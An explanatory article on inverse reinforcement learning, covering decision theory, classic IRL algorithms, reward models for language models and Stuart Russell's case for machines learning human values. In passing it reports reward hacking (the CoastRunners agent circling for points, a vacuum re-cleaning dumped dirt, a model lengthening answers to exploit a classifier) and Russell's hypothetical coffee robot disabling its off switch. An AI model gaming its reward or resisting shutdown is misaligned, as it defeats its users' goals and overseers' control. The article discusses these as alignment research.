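# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn human values from behaviour

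## Behaviour, preference, utility and value

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL reverses this by starting with the behaviour and searching for a reward that would explain it. Much of the interest in IRL comes from the broader question of whether a machine can find out what people value by watching what they do.

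Suppose a household robot sees its owner make coffee every morning. The owner may like coffee, may dislike the taste but need the caffeine, or may be making it for someone who is still asleep. Even the right explanation would not settle whether the robot should help, since the owner may have decided last week to cut down.

For narrower questions, IRL already works at a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice is a favourable case, though, because travellers choose routes often, the alternatives are easy to list, and few people regret their choice on principle.

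### Reinforcement learning and the Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning requires a reward. In chess, the reward is easy to define as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable rule for scrambling an egg or tidying a kitchen to the owner's liking, which is one practical reason to try to learn the reward from people who already do the task well.

Both the forward and the inverse problem usually use the same model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process. At any moment the household is in some state, such as "owner in the kitchen, no coffee yet". The owner takes an action, and what happens next depends partly on chance, because the coffee machine sometimes jams. Each step brings a reward, which may be negative, and later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the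 present state and action, not on how the household got there.

In symbols, which differ a little from author to author, the model has five parts:

- S, the set of states.
- A, the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the owner takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a), the reward function, which gives a number for taking action a in state s. Some authors attach the reward to the state alone, or to the whole transition from s to s′.
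- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it brings on average:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

An optimal policy is one that makes this value as high as possible from every state. Its value satisfies the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

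V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ], where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

In other words, the best action is the one with the best combination of reward now and prospects afterwards.

Suppose the owner's reward is −1 for making coffee, 3 for drinking it and 0 for leaving for work. The machine works nine mornings in ten, and when it jams the owner leaves without coffee. With a discount factor of 0.9, making coffee is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.43. Leaving at once is worth 0, so the owner makes coffee. If the owner is very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.3, making coffee is worth −1 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 3 = −0.19, so the owner leaves. The owner likes coffee equally in both cases. A robot that sees the owner skip coffee therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the owner dislikes coffee or is impatient.

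A robot can instead copy the owner's policy directly, an approach researchers call imitation learning. This requires no theory of what the owner wants, but a copied policy is brittle. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) repeats an early point by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. If the owner moves house, "open the left cupboard and press the green button" becomes useless. Coffee is still worth some bother to the owner, and the robot can use that to work out a new routine in the new kitchen.

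### Preference and utility

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, explains what the numbers in a reward function measure by starting from preference, a person's ranking of outcomes. Numbers can represent this ranking only if it meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two outcomes. Transitivity requires that someone who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as juice, also likes coffee at least as much as juice. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with the original drink and less money.

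An ordinal utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, and only the order of the numbers matters. If the owner likes coffee best, then tea, then having no drink, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 1,000, 2 and 1. This is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but not when the outcomes depend on chance. Take a coin toss between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But replacing the 5 with 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and makes the second toss look better, by 5 to 3.

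Cardinal utility also represents how far apart the outcomes are. Frank Ramsey suggested measuring these gaps with gambles in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the method in 1944. For example, the owner is offered a choice between tea for certain and a gamble that gives coffee with probability p and no drink otherwise, and p is adjusted until the owner does not mind which. If this happens at p = 3/4, and no drink has utility 0 and coffee has utility 1, tea must have utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

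The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Setting no drink at 1 and coffee at 5 puts tea at 4, and these numbers predict exactly the same choices. Each new number is 4 times the old one plus 1. This change preserves the ratio of the gaps, so on either scale the step from tea to coffee is a third of the step from no drink to tea. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this procedure works for anyone whose choices among gambles are consistent in a precise sense. Besides completeness and transitivity, they required two things:

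- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with some probability, and C otherwise, is at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents the person as choosing the option with the highest expected utility. That function is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Since the zero and unit of each person's utility are conventions, the theorem gives no common scale for comparing two people's utilities.

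The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* treats these utilities as cardinal only in the context of lotteries. The 3/4 for tea describes how the owner chooses between gambles over drinks, and treating it as a measure of enjoyment would require a further argument.

The other caution is that people often violate the conditions. The French economist Maurice Allais found an example in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 too. No utility function makes both common answers maximise expected utility, and many people who give them see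 nothing wrong with them on reflection.

In a Markov decision process, the discounted sum of rewards acts as a utility function over whole courses of events, and its scale is just as arbitrary. In the coffee example, multiplying every reward by ten would leave the owner's best policy unchanged.

### What a machine might follow

A utility function represents a person's preferences, even foolish or cruel ones. Whether a machine should act on those preferences is a separate question. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that a machine could follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed or "ideal" preferences, interests, and moral values. When the owner wants a morning coffee, all six mostly lead the robot to do the same thing. They conflict if the owner is also a smoker who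 wants to quit. The owner might tell the robot on Sunday evening to hide the cigarettes and not hand them over, then tell it on Monday morning to bring them.

A robot that follows instructions now has two that conflict. If it follows the latest one, it brings the cigarettes. Gabriel's main worry about instructions is that machines will take them too literally, as with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In the same way, an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race.

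To follow expressed intentions, the robot has to work out what its owner meant. The owner surely meant Sunday's order to cover situations like Monday's, which gives the robot a reason to refuse. But the owner also means what they are saying on Monday. Identifying the intention correctly isn't enough either, because people form intentions that are irrational, misinformed or harmful to others.

The owner's behaviour gives a much clearer answer, because the owner has smoked every morning for years. A robot that follows revealed preferences would fetch the cigarettes and order more before they ran out. Gabriel lists addiction among the reasons people prefer things that harm them. How strange this seems depends partly on what "preference" means. Many economists hold that preferences are only patterns of choice, in which case the smoker does prefer to smoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia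 of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices. On that view, the owner can sincerely judge it better not to smoke and still smoke.

Informed preferences are those the owner would have if rational and fully informed. Acting on them here would probably mean keeping the cigarettes hidden. The robot cannot see these preferences in the owner's behaviour, so it has to correct the ones it observes, which requires some view of what counts as a mistake. The corrected preferences may still not be the ones a doctor would like, since a person could know the statistics on lung cancer and still think smoking worth it. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end.

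If the robot follows the owner's interests, meaning what is objectively good for the owner, health counts heavily against the cigarettes, even if the owner never wanted to quit. But Gabriel mentions both health and autonomy as parts of well-being, and a robot that overrules an adult about a legal habit damages the owner's autonomy to protect their health.

Moral values also take other people into account. Gabriel defines this option as the machine doing what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". One candidate is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A robot that followed it might bring the cigarettes to the balcony but refuse to bring them into a room where a child is sleeping. Of the six options, only this one makes the child's presence matter in its own right.

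Of the six, revealed preference is the closest to what IRL works with, because the data are choices. Inferring the owner's ideal preferences, interests or moral values from those choices requires assumptions that cannot be derived from the choices themselves.

### The inverse problem before 2000

People were trying to infer goals from behaviour long before machine learning researchers took up the problem. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people choose, without appealing to an inner quantity of satisfaction. His proposal became the theory of revealed preference.

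Engineers came to the question separately. In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft, they usually choose a cost, such as a weighted sum of squared errors and squared effort, and derive the control rule that minimises it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked instead which costs would make a given rule optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning back to this work. They also describe how economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, at first for single decisions with immediate results. By 1978 Thomas Sargent was studying decisions made over time, using firms' changing demand for labour.

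Structural estimation grew out of this. Economists fit a model of what people want to data on their choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions applications to workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, and physicians whose treatment decisions reveal how they weigh risks against benefits. Economists usually want to predict what people would do under conditions that nobody has yet observed. Denmark, for instance, has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data contain little direct evidence about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. It found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

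Economists also had to explain why people vary their choices, since an optimal policy in a Markov decision process typically picks a single action in each state. The owner makes coffee on most mornings and tea on some. Economists attribute the variation to influences that the owner knows about and the observer does not, such as a sore throat. A later approach in machine learning instead gives the decision-maker a bonus for randomness. Kang proves that, with suitable settings, both accounts predict exactly the same choice probabilities, so nobody could tell from a record of states and actions which is right.

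Russell named the problem inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where rewards are hard to specify by hand. The proposal that machines should learn human values this way came later. Some authors, including Rawat and Rust, date the field from 2000, when Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defined the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". Optimality is a strong assumption to make about anyone's behaviour, especially that of a smoker who is trying to quit.

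## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function

The classic IRL methods give the robot the states, the actions, the chances of moving between states and the discount factor of a Markov decision process, but not the reward. They also give it a record of what a demonstrator, the person or agent being observed, did. Arora and Doshi describe a loop that many of the methods share. The robot guesses a reward, works out the best behaviour for that reward, compares it with the demonstrator's behaviour and adjusts the guess, repeating these steps until the two behaviours are close. Working out the best behaviour takes the most computation, because it means solving the whole decision problem again in every round.

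The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the demonstrator, and in how they choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell's method from 2000 assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. If the reward depends only on the state, one action can be better than another only by leading to better states. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for optimality from this fact. Let P₁ be the table of chances of reaching each next state when the demonstrator takes their usual action, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. Let V list the value of each state to someone who keeps following the demonstrator's policy. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

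P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state.

V depends on the reward, since the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows: V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition then takes the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The robot knows everything in this formula except R.

Suppose the state is the owner's current drink, and each action determines the next morning's drink. If the owner always chooses coffee, the condition becomes R(coffee) ≥ R(tea), which rules out little more than a preference for tea. Coffee could be worth 100 and tea −100, or both could be worth 0, since any behaviour is optimal for an owner who cares about nothing.

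Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that satisfy the condition. They looked for the reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by the widest margin, summed over all states. They capped the size of the rewards, because otherwise multiplying every reward by ten would widen the margin. They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours simple answers where most states have a reward of zero. The resulting search is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently.

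In the drinks example, with a cap of 1 and a light penalty, the linear programme returns 1 for coffee and −1 for tea. With a heavy penalty, it returns 0 for both. The owner's behaviour shows only that coffee is no worse than tea, and the numbers come from the cap and the penalty.

A robot usually has only a limited record of the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than the whole policy. For this case, Ng and Russell described the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds weights under which the recorded behaviour earns more reward than every policy it has generated so far, then generates a new policy that is optimal for those weights.

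### Matching what the demonstrator achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned a similar scheme into a method with a guarantee. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features, though not necessarily succeeding:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

For driving, φ₁ might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ might be 1 during a collision. The programmer chooses the features, and the weights w are unknown. For any policy π, the robot can add up how much of each feature the policy produces on average, with later moments discounted as usual. Abbeel and Ng call these totals the policy's feature expectations, μ(π). The policy's value is w · μ(π), the sum of each feature expectation multiplied by its weight.

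It follows that two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights are. A robot that spends as much time in each lane as its teacher, and collides as often, does exactly as well by the teacher's standards. It can achieve this without ever finding out what those standards are. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
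2. Find the weights that make the demonstrator beat every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, a person can inspect the policies and pick one. The robot can also choose one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's.

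Abbeel and Ng proved that the mixture performs within ε of the demonstrator on the demonstrator's true reward if that reward is a weighted sum of the features. If the reward is only approximately a weighted sum, the possible shortfall grows with the size of the part that the features don't capture. The guarantee doesn't cover the weights, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may never recover the true reward.

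They also proved how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, and a chance of failure of at most δ, the number is

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure, keeping the error below 1 requires about 19,200 demonstrations in the worst case. The total reward in this example can be at most 10. In a test on a 128-by-128 grid with hidden rewards in a few of its 64 regions, the method approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations.

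The driving experiment used a single demonstration for each style. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in a simulator, on a motorway where every other car was slower. The program had 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers chose a policy by inspection. They did this for five driving styles, several of them appalling:

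| Style | Share of time in collision: demonstrator | Share of time in collision: learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
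| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The last two demonstrators spent the same share of their time in collisions, but one was trying to hit other cars and the second was indifferent to them. For the indifferent demonstrator, in the last row, the weight on collisions is close to zero and the weight on the middle lane is 0.813. The method wasn't guaranteed to get this right, and the researchers had no true reward to check the weights against. Still, this is a good small example of IRL recovering a motive that the crash rate alone would not reveal. The table also shows that IRL infers a reward function whether or not the demonstrator should be imitated.

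### The noisy-choice model

Suppose the owner drinks coffee on eight mornings out of ten and tea on the other two. An optimal chooser would do this only if the two drinks had exactly the same reward. Ng and Russell's condition therefore implies that the owner has no preference, which is hard to believe of someone who chooses coffee four times as often as tea.

A behavioural model is an assumption about how what a person wants leads to what the person does. The most common alternative to optimality makes better options more likely without making them certain. If the available options have values v₁, v₂ and so on, the chance of choosing option i is

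P(i) = exp(vᵢ/λ) / [exp(v₁/λ) + exp(v₂/λ) + …].

The noise parameter λ sets how randomly the person chooses, from almost always picking the best option as λ approaches zero to picking all options with equal probability as λ grows very large. Mistakes also depend on the stakes, since a person who follows this formula often picks the slightly worse of two options with similar rewards but rarely picks a terrible one.

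With only coffee and tea, the formula simplifies. The odds of coffee against tea are exp(d/λ), where d is the value of coffee minus the value of tea. The owner's record gives odds of 8 to 2, or 4 to 1. Setting exp(d/λ) = 4 and taking logarithms gives

d = λ ln 4 ≈ 1.39λ.

Coffee is worth 1.39 more than tea if λ is 1, and 2.77 more if λ is 2. The owner's choices on the ten mornings determine only the ratio d/λ, because a strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same choices as a weak preference with little noise. An analyst who reports that coffee is worth 1.39 more than tea has therefore assumed that λ is 1, often without mentioning it.

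### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ten mornings are not many, and a single best estimate gives no sign of how sure the robot should be. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a probability for every candidate reward. The robot starts with a prior, meaning how plausible each reward seemed before any observations. It multiplies this by the probability of the observed actions if that reward were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

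P(R | observations) ∝ P(observations | R) × P(R).

They use the noisy-choice model to calculate the probability of the actions. The value of an action is the total discounted reward it leads to if the person acts optimally from then on. They write the model with a confidence parameter α, which equals 1/λ.

The coffee example can be worked through by hand. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, which it thinks equally likely at the start: coffee is worth 1 more than tea, or 1 less. Let λ be 1. Under the first hypothesis, the chance of coffee on any morning is e/(1 + e), about 73%. Under the second, it is 1/(1 + e), about 27%. Each coffee morning therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e, about 2.72, and each tea morning divides them by e. After eight of one and two of the other, the odds are

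e⁸ / e² = e⁶ ≈ 403 to 1.

The robot is now 99.75% sure that the owner prefers coffee.

That confidence depends on choices the robot's designers made. With λ = 2, the same ten mornings give odds of e³, only about 20 to 1. With λ = ½, they give e¹², more than 160,000 to 1. With λ = 1, a robot that initially considered a preference for tea 100 times more likely would end at about 4 to 1 in favour of coffee. The calculation also compares only the hypotheses it is given. If the owner drinks coffee for the caffeine and hates the taste, the robot can't discover this by comparing these two hypotheses.

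Multiplying the probabilities of each morning's choice also assumes that the mornings are separate evidence. Ramachandran and Amir require the demonstrator to pursue reward rather than try things out, and to follow a fixed policy that doesn't change with time or with what happened before. An owner working through a sampler box of teas breaks both assumptions. If the two tea mornings came from one lapse, such as forgetting to buy coffee beans, the robot should not count them as two separate pieces of evidence.

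A realistic problem has infinitely many candidate rewards, and the prior has to cover all of them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different tasks. If most states probably don't matter, the prior can concentrate on rewards near zero. If the demonstrator is probably heading for a goal, the prior can favour low rewards in most states and high ones in a few. They show that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method amounts to using the first kind of prior and reporting only the most probable reward.

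There are infinitely many possible reward functions, so the algorithm samples them by a random walk that spends more time near the more probable ones. The average of the sampled reward functions is the robot's estimate. This average is enough for a robot that only has to act. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average reward also has the lowest expected loss, given the robot's remaining uncertainty.

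They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two deliberately imperfect simulated demonstrators. One had stopped learning shortly before finding the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies were also better.

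Each step of the walk can require solving the decision problem again, which makes the method slow. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler that needs much less computation per step and also handles continuous states, such as positions and speeds.

### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Many patterns of behaviour can usually produce the same average feature counts. A driver who averages five motorway miles a trip may drive five every time, or ten on half the trips and none on the rest. Abbeel and Ng's method has no principle for choosing between these patterns. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the most random pattern, as measured by entropy, that still matches the demonstrator's averages, to avoid assuming any regularity that the data don't require.

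This principle leads back to the noisy-choice formula, applied to whole paths instead of single actions. When each action has only one possible result, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(value/λ), where the value of a path is the total reward along it. Ziebart and colleagues leave λ out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, because rescaling the weights has the same effect as changing λ. When chance affects the results of actions, as with a coffee machine that jams, they use a practical approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

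To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway miles if the drivers cover more of them than the model predicts, and lowers the weight on left turns if the drivers make fewer than predicted. It stops when the predicted and observed counts agree. The feature expectations then match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies.

Applying the formula to paths changes the predicted probabilities whenever a decision has several stages. Suppose a driver can get from A to B by three equally good routes. The road forks at A, with route 3 on one side and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2 on the other. Ramachandran and Amir's model applies the noise at each junction, so the driver takes each side of the first fork half the time. Route 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. In the maximum entropy model, each route gets a third. The junction-by-junction model can even make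 the best route less likely than a worse one, just because the best one has more forks.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models using GPS records they collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded around 30% that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for fitting and kept the other 7,403 for testing. Their model of the road network had more than 300,000 road segments, which they described by road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between segments. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

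| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, which developed from Ng and Russell's approach, searches for weights that make the driver's route clearly better than the alternatives. It does badly when no such weights exist, which is common with imperfect drivers. The two noisy-choice models did better, and applying the noise to whole routes gave a small but statistically significant improvement.

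The fastest-route model, which has no learned preferences, got 72.4% of the distance right. Most of what a taxi driver does follows from wanting to arrive soon. Learning the remaining preferences added about six percentage points, and the best model still missed a fifth of the distance. The model also used one set of weights for all 25 drivers, so it could not represent differences between them.

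Later researchers replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn a reward that is not a simple sum of features. But the network's weights are much harder to interpret.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

All four methods take much more work than imitation learning. If the robot will face only situations the owner has already faced, copying the owner may be enough.

A copied policy stops working when the owner moves house. The same problem arises in driving, where Abbeel and Ng note that a car can't repeat an expert's exact movements because the traffic is different each time. In their grid test, one copying method repeated the expert's action in places where it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than IRL because it learned nothing about places the expert had not visited, whereas a reward for reaching a certain region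 applies from every starting point.

A machine can also use a reward learned from a demonstrator with a different body. A robot with wheels and one arm can't copy its owner holding a cup in one hand and opening the fridge with the other, but it can still try to get a hot drink on the table by eight o'clock using the movements it has. Arora and Doshi give the example of helicopter flight, where researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used reinforcement learning to teach advanced manoeuvres to a remote-controlled helicopter.

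This only works if the reward describes the right things. A reward for pressing the green button is no more useful in a new kitchen than a copied policy. Many rewards also fit the same behaviour, so two that lead to the same actions in the old kitchen may lead to different actions in the new one.

### Learning from comparisons

Chatbots based on large language models have brought a related method into very wide use. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the end. The policy is the language model. Only the reward is missing, because nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is.

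Developers often begin by training the model to copy good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes its basic form as a cycle of three steps: collect people's comparisons of pairs of the model's recent outputs, fit a reward model to the comparisons, and train the policy to score highly on the reward model. The reward model is usually a neural network that reads an answer and returns a single number, r. It predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

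P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is the noisy-choice model with two options and λ set to 1. If people prefer answer A in eight comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting reward difference is ln 4, just as for coffee and tea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Adding 5 to every answer's score would change none of the predictions.

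A reward model and a Bayesian IRL system use the same formula to infer rewards from choices, but they observe different kinds of choice. In IRL, people act for their own purposes, and the robot has to work out what each action would lead to. In a comparison, people choose between answers that have already been written, so fitting the reward doesn't require solving a decision problem repeatedly. People can also judge things they can't do. In an example from The Gradient, almost anyone can tell whether a simulated runner is running properly, even though almost nobody could specify the control signals that would make it run.

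On the other hand, picking the better of two answers for a company's dataset is unusual behaviour, because the person choosing may not have to live with the result. Someone comparing medical advice for a stranger doesn't, unlike someone choosing a coffee to drink.

A method can also combine the two kinds of data. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) fits the comparison formula to patients' records without asking anyone to compare them. It counts the course of treatment of each patient who was stable or treated by experts as preferred to that of each patient who went into shock or deteriorated towards it. It then looks for rewards that give the preferred courses higher totals.

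### Rewards from demonstrations for language models

Copying good answers teaches a language model to produce similar text, but it doesn't produce a reward function that can be inspected or reused. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) tried to extract one from the same answers. Their method, PARED, trains a small classifier to distinguish these demonstrations from the model's own answers. The more an answer resembles a demonstration, according to the classifier's output, the higher its reward.

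The classifier's input is eight features of each answer rather than its text: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. It also uses the squares and pairwise products of these features. This makes PARED closely related to Abbeel and Ng's method, which matched only the averages of the features. PARED's classifier can do no better than guessing once the two sets of answers have the same averages for the features, their squares and their pairwise products.

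In the main experiment, the researchers used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate classifier for each audience. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if the verdict changed. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won, excluding ties.

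| Further training | Starting from the original model | Starting after copying the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.0% |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward model. Here the preferred answers were the demonstrations, and the others were the model's own.

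PARED did worse than plain copying when it started from the original model, but better when it started from a model already trained by copying. The third row of results is the most informative comparison for IRL because both methods there used the same demonstrations. PARED led by about four points in that row, which is close to the margin of error. Maximising the two quality scores after copying made the model worse, so it mattered that PARED had learned from the demonstrations how to weigh its features. With only 500 demonstrations, copying alone had a win rate of 57.9%, and PARED after copying had a win rate of 65.5%.

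The results varied in other settings. With Google's Gemma 3-4B in place of Qwen, PARED after copying had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 50.1% for copying alone, but maximising the quality scores directly did better, at 75.9%.

The most useful finding was that fitting the classifier only once led the model to write overly long answers. The fixed classifier rewarded length, and the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier rated the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the real demonstrations about 92% of the time, yet the win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier during training kept answers to around 648 tokens, and leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well. Because the reward had only a few named parts, the researchers could see in its coefficients what had gone wrong.

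Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The experiment therefore tests whether IRL can recover one model's style of answering well enough for another model to rate the answers highly, which is quite different from learning what people value.

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose learning a reward directly from expert data, without involving any policy, so that people can inspect it, correct it and use it for several models. They argue that developers usually build learned safe behaviour into a particular model, then have to start again with the next one. Under their proposal, automated testers would search the reward for mistakes, and a human expert would approve each repair.

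This is an untested design, and the experiment on length shows why it may be hard to get right. PARED's reward worked for the answers it was fitted on but failed once the model had changed. A reward meant for many future models would have to work on behaviour that none of its builders had seen, or its testers would have to find the loopholes before models exploited them.

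## The proposal that machines should learn what people want by watching them

In 2015 Stuart Russell began to argue publicly that IRL, already used to explain how people drive, could also supply the objective for machines far more capable than any that existed then, because nobody would be able to write that objective down.

### Russell's argument

The argument starts from the danger of a capable machine with the wrong objective. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell observed that AI researchers had worked hard on maximising a given objective but had treated the choice of objective as someone else's job. A machine can be excellent at maximising its objective and still make terrible decisions. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its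 best plan is to empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again.

A vacuum cleaner can do little worse than leave the floor dirty, but a more capable machine has more ways to pursue its objective, some of which involve stopping people from interfering. In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell imagines a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

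The next premise is that people can't specify the right objective in full. Russell and colleagues wrote that turning a whole body of law into a utility function was far beyond anyone's ability, and that the result would be unsatisfactory anyway, because legislators rely on people with shared background values to interpret the law case by case. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell describes a domestic robot that finds hungry children and an empty fridge, and puts the cat in the oven. A designer could add a rule against cooking cats, but it wouldn't protect other pets, such as goldfish.

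Russell's third premise is that behaviour is evidence of what people want. A robot that watches its owner grind beans and steam milk every morning can learn that coffee matters to the owner. Books, films and the web also record how people react to each other's actions, or as Russell put it to Quanta, "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". These reactions provide evidence that the actions alone don't. Plenty of people steal, for example, and a machine that counted only thefts would miss that most people disapprove of stealing.

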